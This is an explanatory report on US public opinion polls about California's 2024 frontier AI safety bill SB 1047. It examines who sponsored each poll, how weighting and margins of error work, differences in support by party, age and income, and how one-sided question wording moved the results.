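# US Public Opinion on Regulating Frontier AI in 2024: How Support for Safety Bills Varied by Party, Age and Income

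## The bill, the pollsters and how to read a gap between groups

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It was the first US bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, that pollsters repeatedly asked voters about. Groups that wanted the bill ran or paid for several of these polls, its opponents circulated another, and a supporter and a critic wrote one together. The pollsters published crosstabs, tables that break down answers by group, such as party or age. These give a first indication of which Americans wanted such a law, but they need careful reading because most of the pollsters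 had a side in the debate and each group in a crosstab has few respondents.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered very few models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Someone who adapted such a model fell under the bill only if they spent more than $10 million on the further training. *SB 1047* (June 2024), the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the targets as models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

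Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it did not cover open models that people had downloaded and ran themselves. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model carried out with little human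 oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill protected employees who disclosed dangers. A separate part would have set up a consortium to plan, but not build, CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the legislature funded it.

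Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to receive developers' safety protocols and yearly certifications. On August 15 Wiener removed the division and a perjury penalty in amendments that he said met the concerns of the AI company Anthropic, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The division's main duties went to an existing agency, however, and a supervising Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members to nine, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary for one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments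 also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. People polled before mid-August were therefore judging a somewhat stricter bill than the one Newsom received.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, and the Senate agreed the next day. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, while FastDemocracy lists 48 votes in favor. In the veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The governor also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

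Democratic voters looking to party leaders for guidance would have found them on both sides of the bill. Wiener, its author, was a Democrat, as were Newsom and the eight California members of Congress who wrote to him in August asking for a veto.

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, a year to the day after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The New York State Senate reported in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. From January 1, 2027, the act's final version will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents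 and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Polls about these later laws concern lighter measures than SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called the California bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

### Who paid for the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI, ran at least three polls of California voters on SB 1047. AIPI stated its purpose openly in its July poll release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, which described a need for an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and spoke of pressing lawmakers to act. Colson wanted a stronger bill than the one the legislature passed. In early August, he argued in AIPI's *Californians Support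 Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* against removing the Frontier Model Division, but Wiener removed it within two weeks.

After critics attacked AIPI's earlier surveys, Colson wrote the questions for its third California poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. That poll, the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, is the only one of these polls whose wording both a supporter and an opponent approved.

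Economic Security California Action was one of the bill's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill, not legislators. The other two were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin worked, and Encode Justice. Economic Security California Action's national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned YouGov to poll registered voters nationwide from September 11 to 13, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, with the aim of getting him to sign it. The group announced the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

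The technology trade associations and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The polling firm Bold Decision surveyed likely voters for the opposing camp from August 9 to 12, and Rosenblatt (2024) reported the findings in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo that leaves the client unnamed. The client was probably the Chamber, which promoted the poll to the press before the Assembly vote and used the same firm for a survey of its own that November. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

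The Pew Research Center and university survey teams don't campaign for or against bills. Pew takes no positions on legislation, and academics generally publish their questionnaires in full and answer to reviewers. But they seldom ask about a particular bill when it matters. The University of California's Berkeley IGS Poll was questioning the state's likely voters while Bold Decision was in the field, but *Tabulations from an Early August 2024 Poll of California Likely Voters* (DiCamillo, 2024) reported on ballot propositions. Because independent pollsters have mostly asked about AI regulation in general terms, the only poll on a specific bill is often one from a campaign.

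A campaign can draw a sound sample and still influence what the public learns, either through the wording, which moved the totals on SB 1047 a great deal, or by withholding a poll with embarrassing results. These choices affect gaps between groups less than they affect totals, because a question that favors a bill may raise support among Democrats and Republicans alike. But some wording can change the gaps too. A mention of "state bureaucrats", for example, will probably move Republicans more than Democrats.

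### Samples, panels and weights

Pollsters sample different populations. Pew usually surveys adults. YouGov's September poll covered registered voters, while Bold Decision and the AIPI–Ball poll covered likely voters. Likely voters are people the pollster expects to vote, generally because they say they will or have voted before. They are older on average than adults overall, and the young people among them follow politics more closely than others their age, so the age gap among likely voters may differ from the one among all adults.

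How pollsters recruit people matters more. All four SB 1047 polls in the table below questioned people online. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, and AIPI's web panels are of the same general kind. Pew recruits a probability panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a known chance of selection, and it provides internet access to those who lack it. With an opt-in panel, nobody knows that chance, so the pollster has to rely on weighting to correct the sample.

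Weighting means counting some respondents more than others. If people under 30 make up 10 percent of a sample but 15 percent of voters, each of them counts one and a half times. YouGov weighted its September sample by gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports weights from 0.35 to 3.5, so the respondent with the largest weight counted ten times as much as the one with the smallest. Weights can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If the over-65s who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people their age, weighting by age will not correct for that difference, and the age gap will be wrong even if the total is about right.

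Weighting also adds noise, which a pollster should include in the margin of error. This margin is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who was sampled, at 95 percent confidence. For a share p among n respondents, the formula without weighting is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people split evenly. To allow for weighting, the pollster multiplies this by √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov's poll had a CV of 0.37, so the multiplier was 1.07. The published margins show that not every firm makes this adjustment.

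| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Margin from sample size alone | Size of simple random sample with the published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 9 | 1,000 California voters | ±5.2 | ±3.1 | about 355 |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 1,005 California likely voters | ±3.09 | ±3.09 | about 1,005 |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 US registered voters | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | about 1,000 |
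| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 California likely voters | ±3.5 | ±3.1 | about 785 |

Bold Decision's margin of error is exactly what an unweighted sample would give, so the firm either did not weight its answers or left the weights out of the calculation. AIPI's July margin is larger than the other pollsters' but may be more accurate. A margin that far above the unweighted one normally means that some respondents were weighted to represent many others. None of these margins covers bias from question wording or from who joins a panel.

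### The margin of error of a gap

The party gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it, and it is negative when Republicans give it more. The age gap is the youngest group's percentage minus the oldest group's, and the income gap the highest income group's minus the lowest's. Each has a wider margin than either of the two figures in it, since chance can push both. For shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people the margin is

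1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

multiplied, as before, by the allowance for weighting.

In a hypothetical poll, 75 percent of 300 Democrats and 65 percent of 300 Republicans support a bill. The two terms under the square root are 0.000625 and 0.000758. The square root of their sum is 0.037, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.073. The party gap is therefore 10 points, give or take about 7, so the true gap could reasonably be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Weights like YouGov's would raise the margin to nearly 8 points. If weighting accounted for all the extra margin in AIPI's July poll and affected each group equally, the same multiplier would raise the margin here to about 12 points, and a 10-point gap could then be due to chance.

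A common mistake is to compare a gap with the headline margin for the whole poll, which is far too small. Checking whether the two groups' own ranges overlap is also a mistake, because a gap can exceed its margin even when they do, as in the invented poll (70.1 to 79.9 for Democrats, 59.6 to 70.4 for Republicans). A crosstab also contains dozens of gaps, and where no real differences exist, about one in twenty will still pass the test by luck. A modest gap with the same sign in several pollsters' surveys is therefore better evidence than a large one that appears once.

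### Age mixed with party, income with education

Pollsters also define the groups differently. Some count people as Democrats or Republicans only if they identify that way. Others ask independents which party they lean toward and count these "leaners" with that party. This makes the party groups larger and usually narrows the gap between them a little, because leaners tend to hold their views less firmly. Age bands vary too. The AI Policy Institute (2024) used 18 to 44 as the youngest group in the crosstabs of its July poll, which is too broad to separate out people in their twenties.

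The same crosstabs have one column for each age band, sex and racial group, but none for combinations such as women over 65. This is normal, but it means a reader cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of anything that varies with age. Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans support a bill at every age, and that Democrats are 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old, with Republicans making up the rest. Support will then be 72 percent among the young and 68 percent among the old, a gap of 4 points even though age itself makes no difference. If older people in each party were instead 4 points more favorable than younger ones, support would be 72 percent in both age groups, and the crosstab would show no gap despite the real difference.

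Income and education raise the same difficulty. People with high incomes are more likely to hold degrees, so a gap in support between income groups may reflect a difference in education. Weighting does not solve this, because it makes the sample resemble the population, where income and education are also correlated. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs each respondent's answers, either to compare people with the same education at different incomes or to estimate both effects in one regression.

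## The national YouGov poll of September 2024: support by party, ideology, age, income and vote

A YouGov poll commissioned by Economic Security Project Action gives the fullest published breakdown of support for SB 1047. YouGov interviewed 1,136 registered voters nationwide from September 11 to 13, 2024, about two weeks after the legislature passed the bill. The crosstabs cover party, ideology, age, household income and 2020 vote, and include the only breakdown of opinion on the bill by income found so far. But the group was working to get the bill signed, and respondents heard no argument against it.

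The questions were part of an omnibus, a survey in which several clients buy space for their questions. YouGov Blue probably conducted it, since its *Registered Voter Omnibus Crosstabs* (2021) has nearly the same title and layout as this poll's published results. YouGov describes YouGov Blue as its division for Democratic and progressive clients. The client published only its own questions, so readers cannot check which topics came before them.

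### The three questions

YouGov told respondents that the California legislature had passed a bill to regulate AI, and that it could affect the whole country because so many AI companies are based in the state. The bill, as described, would require companies developing the next generation of the most powerful systems to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The Attorney General could hold the company accountable if it failed to do either. Respondents then said whether they strongly or somewhat supported or opposed the bill, or were not sure.

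For the second question, YouGov explained that Governor Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill and asked whether he should sign or reject it. It offered no "not sure" or neutral answer. YouGov followed up by asking whether respondents felt that way strongly or somewhat.

The third question repeated the choice after adding that the bill "would also create a publicly owned and operated cloud computing center" for companies of all sizes and academic researchers. This overstated the final bill, which provided only for a consortium to plan such a center.

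| Group | Weighted number | Support the bill (%) | Strongly support (%) | Sign it (%) | Sign it, with computing center (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 1,136 | 78 | 54 | 80 | 72 |
| Democrats | 548 | 85 | 64 | 90 | 85 |
| Independents | 49 | 77 | 40 | 77 | 70 |
| Republicans | 539 | 71 | 45 | 71 | 59 |
| Liberals | 354 | 86 | 67 | 91 | 86 |
| Moderates | 368 | 78 | 48 | 79 | 72 |
| Conservatives | 414 | 71 | 48 | 72 | 59 |
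| Biden voters, 2020 | 539 | 86 | 62 | 90 | 84 |
| Trump voters, 2020 | 492 | 71 | 47 | 72 | 59 |
| Did not vote in 2020 | 84 | 70 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 177 | 86 | 56 | 88 | 86 |
| Ages 30 to 44 | 260 | 83 | 53 | 86 | 77 |
| Ages 45 to 54 | 183 | 75 | 56 | 79 | 66 |
| Ages 55 to 64 | 213 | 75 | 52 | 77 | 68 |
| Ages 65 and over | 303 | 74 | 55 | 75 | 66 |
| Income under $50,000 | 417 | 75 | 55 | 78 | 70 |
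| Income $50,000 to $100,000 | 331 | 80 | 51 | 82 | 75 |
| Income over $100,000 | 280 | 82 | 54 | 83 | 74 |

The figures for support add the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers, which YouGov rounded separately, so they may be off by a point.

Economic Security Project Action's press release led with the 80 percent who wanted Newsom to sign. The 72 percent from the third question appears in the full crosstabs but not in the release or the organization's separate summary of key results. The release also presented the national figure as consistent with polling in California, including a Latino Community Foundation (2024) poll in which 75 percent of Latino voters supported SB 1047.

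The next table gives the gaps between groups, each with a margin of error that accounts for YouGov's weighting. The ideology gap is liberals minus conservatives, and the vote gap is Biden voters minus Trump voters. The margins are approximate because YouGov published weighted group sizes, not the number of people interviewed in each group, and because the weights may vary more in some groups than in others.

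| Gap, in percentage points | Support the bill | Sign it | Sign it, with computing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 14 ± 5 | 19 ± 5 | 26 ± 5 |
| Ideology | 15 ± 6 | 19 ± 6 | 27 ± 6 |
| 2020 vote | 15 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 25 ± 6 |
| Age | 12 ± 8 | 13 ± 7 | 20 ± 8 |
| Income | 7 ± 7 | 5 ± 6 | 4 ± 7 |

### Party, ideology and vote

Democrats were more favorable than Republicans on all three questions, by much more than chance would explain. The gaps by ideology and vote are almost the same size as the party gap, but they add little evidence because most liberals are Democrats and most Democrats voted for Biden, so the three rows largely compare the same people. On whether Newsom should sign, moderates were closer to conservatives than to liberals.

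The sample included only 49 independents (4 percent), almost certainly because YouGov counted leaners with the parties, so their figures are of little use. Their 77 percent support for signing has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 64 percent, well below the Republican figure, to 90 percent, which matches the Democratic one.

Much of the difference between the parties was in how strongly people supported the bill. On the first question, 64 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were strongly in favor, a gap of 19 points, give or take 6. More Republicans than Democrats supported it "somewhat" (26 percent to 21), which narrowed the gap in total support to 14 points. Only 9 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats strongly opposed it. The follow-up question on signing the bill had similar results, with 60 percent of Democrats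 and 43 percent of Republicans strongly in favor of a signature. Republican support was therefore broad but fairly soft, and opponents of the bill would probably have found it easier to weaken than Democratic support.

The party gap in support grew from 14 to 19 points when YouGov removed the "not sure" option, which 7 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans had chosen on the first question. Democratic support rose from 85 to 90 percent and opposition from 7 to 10. Republican support stayed at 71 percent while opposition rose from 17 to 29, an increase equal to the entire unsure group. These are net changes, so some people who had given an opinion may have switched sides, but the simplest reading is that most undecided Democrats chose to support the bill and most undecided Republicans chose to oppose it.

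The second question was also the first to name Newsom, a Democrat whom many Republicans dislike. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), a draft of a book on political persuasion, the political scientist Alexander Coppock distinguishes arguments about a policy from signals about which groups back it. He writes that such signals can raise support in one party and lower it in the other. Newsom had not taken a position on the bill, so naming him was a weak signal at most. But YouGov added his name and removed the "not sure" option at the same time, and the crosstabs do not show the effect of each change separately.

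With the computing center added, the gap between the parties widened again, to 26 points. Support for signing fell by 12 points among Republicans and by 5 among Democrats. But Democratic support had started at 90 percent, and in a group that lopsided the same shift in opinion moves the percentage less. Comparing odds allows for this. The ratio of Democrats who wanted Newsom to sign to those who wanted a rejection fell from 9 to 1 on the second question to 5.7 to 1 on the third, a drop of 37 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 2.4 to 1 to 1.4 to 1, a drop of 41 percent. By that measure the computing center put off both parties about equally. Republicans may be warier of publicly owned facilities, but the wider gap is only weak evidence of that.

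### Age

Support for signing fell with age, from 88 percent among people under 30 to 86, 79, 77 and then 75 percent among those 65 and over. The 13-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups has a wide margin of error because the youngest group had only 177 people, but a decline at every step is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between those two groups alone.

Voters divided differently by age than by party. The youngest and oldest groups were about equally likely to support the bill strongly (56 and 55 percent). The youngest were more likely to support it mildly (30 percent versus 19), while the oldest were more likely to oppose it strongly (11 percent versus 4) or be unsure (9 percent versus 4).

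Young voters lean Democratic, and the crosstabs do not separate age from party, but a rough calculation suggests that party explains only part of the age gap. If 90 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans wanted the bill signed regardless of age, the youngest group would have to be about nine-tenths Democratic to reach 88 percent support, and the oldest only about one-fifth Democratic to come down to 75 percent. The real difference between the generations is much smaller. If Democrats made up 65 percent of the youngest voters and 45 percent of the oldest, party would account for less than 4 of the 13 points. On the third question, support was slightly higher among the youngest voters (86 percent) than among Democrats as a whole (85 percent). No mix of Democrats and Republicans could produce that if age made no difference within the parties, though a one-point difference could easily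 be chance.

The computing center widened the age gap from 13 to 20 points. Support fell by 2 points in the youngest group and 9 in the oldest. The difference remains when support is measured in odds, which fell by 16 percent among the young and 35 percent among the old. Young people may have liked the idea of shared computing power, or minded it less. The sample included so few of them that a handful of different answers would change the result.

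A more serious doubt is that some of the young respondents may not have been young. Opt-in panels like YouGov's attract some people who click through surveys for the reward and lie about who they are, often claiming to be under 30. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3 percent of that age group agreed.

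Bogus respondents also tend to pick answers near the top of a list, and the published results list "Sign it" before "Reject it". Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested this effect on 11,114 opt-in respondents by reversing the order of the answers to 13 questions. On average, putting an answer first raised its share by 11 points among people who gave their age as 18 to 29, and by 3 points among those who gave it as 65 or over. If YouGov always showed "Sign it" first and its panel behaved the same way, the age gap would be about 8 points wider than with "Reject it" first, so the order of the answers could account for more than half of the 13-point gap.

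The distortion was probably smaller. Mercer drew the sample from Lucid Marketplace, an exchange that supplies respondents from many sources, so the size of the effect may differ on YouGov's panel. YouGov may also have varied the order of the answers. The first question allows a partial check because its published results list "strongly support" first. Young people who chose the top answer without reading should have raised that figure for their age group, but it was only one point higher than among the oldest group. The check is inconclusive because young people did choose "somewhat support" more often, and that answer was second of five.

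### Income

Income made much less difference. In households with incomes over $100,000, 83 percent of voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, compared with 78 percent in households under $50,000. This 5-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about 6 points, so there may be no difference in the wider population. The gap was 7 points on the first question, about equal to its margin of error, and 4 points on the third.

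Even the 7-point gap in support between the lowest and highest income groups mostly reflects uncertainty about an unfamiliar bill. On that question, 11 percent of the lowest income group were unsure, compared with 6 percent of the highest. Opposition was nearly the same, at 14 and 12 percent.

Education may explain some of the income gap, but the crosstabs do not separate the two. Among college graduates, 85 percent favored signing, compared with 78 percent of people without a degree, and this 7-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. On the first question, the education gap was 10 points. It again came entirely from mild support, since 54 percent of both groups were strongly in favor.

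The income figures also leave out nearly one in ten respondents, who did not give an income. The three bands add up to 1,028 of the 1,136 people surveyed. The top band includes about a quarter of the sample, many of them in two-earner households on ordinary salaries, so it is too broad to show the views of the rich, or of the investors and executives who lobbied against the bill.

### What one-sided wording does to the results

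The obvious objection to the poll is that YouGov described the bill in terms few people could dislike. Respondents heard about catastrophic harms and reasonable safeguards, but not what the rules would cost or why technology companies and several prominent Democrats opposed them. YouGov asked for a view "based on what you've heard about this bill", and most people outside California had probably heard little beyond the description they had just read.

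In late August, after the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll whose question listed only the bill's drawbacks, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, told The American Prospect that the poll looked like "a thinly veiled attempt to manipulate public opinion". Two weeks later, her group's national affiliate was running a YouGov poll whose question listed only benefits. Its wording was milder than the Chamber's and closer to the text of the bill, but it was no more balanced.

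In an article on its own wording experiments, YouGov describes the argument that agree-or-disagree questions inflate support because people tend to go along with a suggestion, particularly when they have little prior information or no strong opinion. The SB 1047 questions avoided that format by naming both possible answers, but the description before them was still unbalanced. In the same week, the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball gave likely California voters arguments from both sides, and 62 percent supported the bill, 16 points fewer than in YouGov's first question. The two samples came from different populations, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains most of it. The 80 percent figure is best read as the share of voters who liked the sponsor's description of the bill, and it is a poor guide to what they would have thought after hearing a debate.

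The gaps between groups are more trustworthy if the favorable description moved each group by a similar amount, and there is good experimental evidence that arguments usually have this effect. Coppock gathered many experiments in which researchers randomly chose some people to receive information favoring one side of an issue, then compared their opinions with those of people who did not. Democrats and Republicans, and young and old people, generally moved in the same direction by similar amounts, typically around 5 points, so groups that had disagreed beforehand still did.

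"About the same amount" is only approximate, however. In one of these experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favor of a flat income tax, and rated the idea on a seven-point scale. The article raised Republicans' ratings by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54 among online participants, and by 0.52 and 0.29 among policy professionals. In both groups, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats toward Paul's position. A similar difference could change the party gap on SB 1047 by several points, but would be unlikely to reverse it.

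The two polls from that week allow a rough test. The AI Policy Institute gave Californians arguments from both sides and found support of 68 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. Those figures are 17 and 18 points lower than in YouGov's first question, but the party gap is nearly the same, at 15 points compared with YouGov's 14.

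## California polls on SB 1047: how the wording changed the answer

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 in at least seven statewide surveys between May and September 2024, and found support ranging from 28 to 77 percent. Few voters can have known much about a technical state bill, so most respondents probably judged it by the description in the survey, and these descriptions varied widely.

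David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters in May for the earliest survey, the *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). A sponsor of the bill paid for it, and The American Prospect identified that sponsor as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. AIPI ran polls in July, early August and late August, then the joint poll with Dean Ball in September. Bold Decision ran a survey for the bill's opponents in mid-August. Political scientists at three California universities were the only pollsters with no side in the debate. They included the bill in a September election survey and reported the result in USC's *State poll* (2024).

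| Poll | Position of the client or pollster | Dates | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | For the bill | May 18–22 | 800 likely voters | For only | 77 | – | 9 ± 7 |
| AI Policy Institute, July | For | July 9 | 1,000 voters | Both sides | 59 | 20 | 27 ± 12 |
| AI Policy Institute, August | For | August 4–5 | 1,000 voters | Probably both sides | 65 | 25 | 15 ± 11 |
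| Rosenblatt (Bold Decision) | Against | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters | Against only | 28 | 46 | – |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball | One for, one against | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides | 62 | 25 | 15 ± 8 |
| USC and partners | None | September 12–25 | 1,685 likely voters | – | 57 | 15 | – |

A dash marks information missing from the pollster's summary. The margins on the party gaps are rough because the summaries do not give the number of Democrats and Republicans. These margins are based on the assumption that each sample was 45 percent Democrats and 27 percent Republicans, close to the makeup of California's electorate. AIPI's late-August poll, not in the table, found 70 percent support, according to The American Prospect.

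### What each pollster told respondents

David Binder Research described the proposal in almost the same words that YouGov later used in its national poll, mentioning safety tests, reasonable safeguards and enforcement by the Attorney General. It did not mention costs or objections. After hearing this description, 77 percent of voters were in favor, including 55 percent of all voters who were strongly in favor. The firm then gave more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose to 82 percent, increasing by a few points in each party.

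The firm sampled voters well, but its question was unbalanced. It drew respondents from the voter file, which records who is registered and which elections they voted in, and reached them by phone, text and email in English and Spanish. AIPI used online panels and interviewed only in English. When YouGov asked voters nationwide Economic Security Project Action's version of the question in September, 78 percent supported the bill, one point more than in California four months earlier. Californians evidently liked the sponsors' description as much as other Americans did, so the lower support in the joint poll that September is unlikely to reflect something specific to California.

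The AI Policy Institute's July poll presented arguments from both sides. The full question, which appears in the institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), begins with a fairly neutral summary of the bill, which would require companies to run safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. The supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons follows. The opponents' argument comes last and is fairly long. It calls the supporters' case "fear mongering" and predicts that red tape will drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. With this wording, 59 percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure.

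In its August release, the AI Policy Institute paraphrased each side's arguments in much the same terms, so the poll question was probably similar. Sixty-five percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

Rosenblatt's memo shows that Bold Decision, by contrast, first told respondents that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. California had about 18 million jobs at the time. The firm then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Next, it described SB 1047 as creating a new state agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed", and said small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such regulations would lead companies to leave, taking investment and jobs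 with them. Given this description, 28 percent of respondents supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral.

AIPI's July respondents also heard about red tape, companies leaving and harm to small developers, but they still backed the bill by almost three to one. Bold Decision's question described possible drawbacks but gave no reason for the bill, and did not mention safety, testing or catastrophic harm.

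### The push-poll charge

Just before the Assembly's final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce got the Bold Decision result into Politico's California newsletter but did not at first publish the full poll. The American Prospect obtained the question and showed it to supporters of the bill. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a bill nobody was proposing. A Democratic strategist with no connection to SB 1047 told the magazine the question was "really badly biased" and was surprised that only 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill.

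Rosenblatt did not comment before the article appeared. But the magazine reported the survey as the Chamber's own, and Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, defended the wording. She said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties. It is therefore fairly safe to assume the Chamber was the client.

This was partly true. The fines were about the right size, since the maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train was $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation. But few people who read "small startup companies" would picture developers that spend that much on a model.

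The claim about a new agency also had more basis than critics acknowledged. The bill still included the Frontier Model Division when Bold Decision did its interviews. Wiener removed it three days after they ended, before the Chamber promoted the poll. The California Assembly committee's amendments had placed the division under a Board of Frontier Models and would have let it revise the definition of a covered model from 2027. Those powers were real but fell far short of deciding how companies could develop AI.

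A push poll, strictly speaking, is a campaign message disguised as a survey and delivered to as many voters as possible, with little interest in their answers. Bold Decision's poll does not quite fit that definition, because the firm interviewed an ordinary sample of about a thousand people and reported what they said. Campaigns often run surveys like this privately to find out which attacks work, and the poll was useful for that purpose. It showed that opponents could turn a plurality against SB 1047 if voters heard only their side. But it was a mistake to present the result as public opinion on the bill.

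Rosenblatt's summary reports that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt the economy, but none of the five questions in the memo measures that concern. Fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill after reading that companies might leave California.

### The poll that an advocate and a critic wrote together

By September each side had a poll that the other dismissed. Lovely (2024), in the Guardian opinion article *Californians Want Controls on AI*, acknowledged that opponents called the supporters' surveys biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for them. The AI Policy Institute presented its joint poll as a response to such criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, describes it as their answer to the Chamber's poll. Both explanations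 could be true. Astral Codex Ten calls the arrangement an adversarial collaboration, which is research in which people who disagree settle on a method together before seeing the result, so that neither side can easily blame the method afterwards.

Colson and Ball's first question begins with a description of the bill. Developers of large models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. A new state board would regulate the models, and the Attorney General could bring civil actions. The question then presents opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition and even for safety research. The supporters' argument, which comes last this time, is about the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

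Support was 62 percent and opposition 25 percent. Like Bold Decision's respondents, these respondents knew that the bill would create a new regulator, and most still supported it.

The second question gave a longer case against the bill, in which opponents raised the concentration of power and also argued that AI laws should address current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. In the third question, Colson and Ball named supporters and critics of the bill. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. Critics included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organizations, and many AI startups and investors.

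| Joint poll, percent for and against | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 to 25 | 68 for | 58 for | 53 for | 15 |
| Agree more with supporters' or opponents' arguments | 54 to 28 | 61 to 24 | – | 46 to 35 | 15 |
| Agree more with the named supporters or critics | 48 to 33 | 50 to 32 | 45 to 28 | 47 to 38 | 3 |

The bill's side led on all three questions, but its lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as the questions presented more of the case against it. The same people answered all three, so differences between samples cannot explain the decline. In the later questions, however, they were choosing a side in an argument, and a person can support a bill while finding its critics more convincing on some points.

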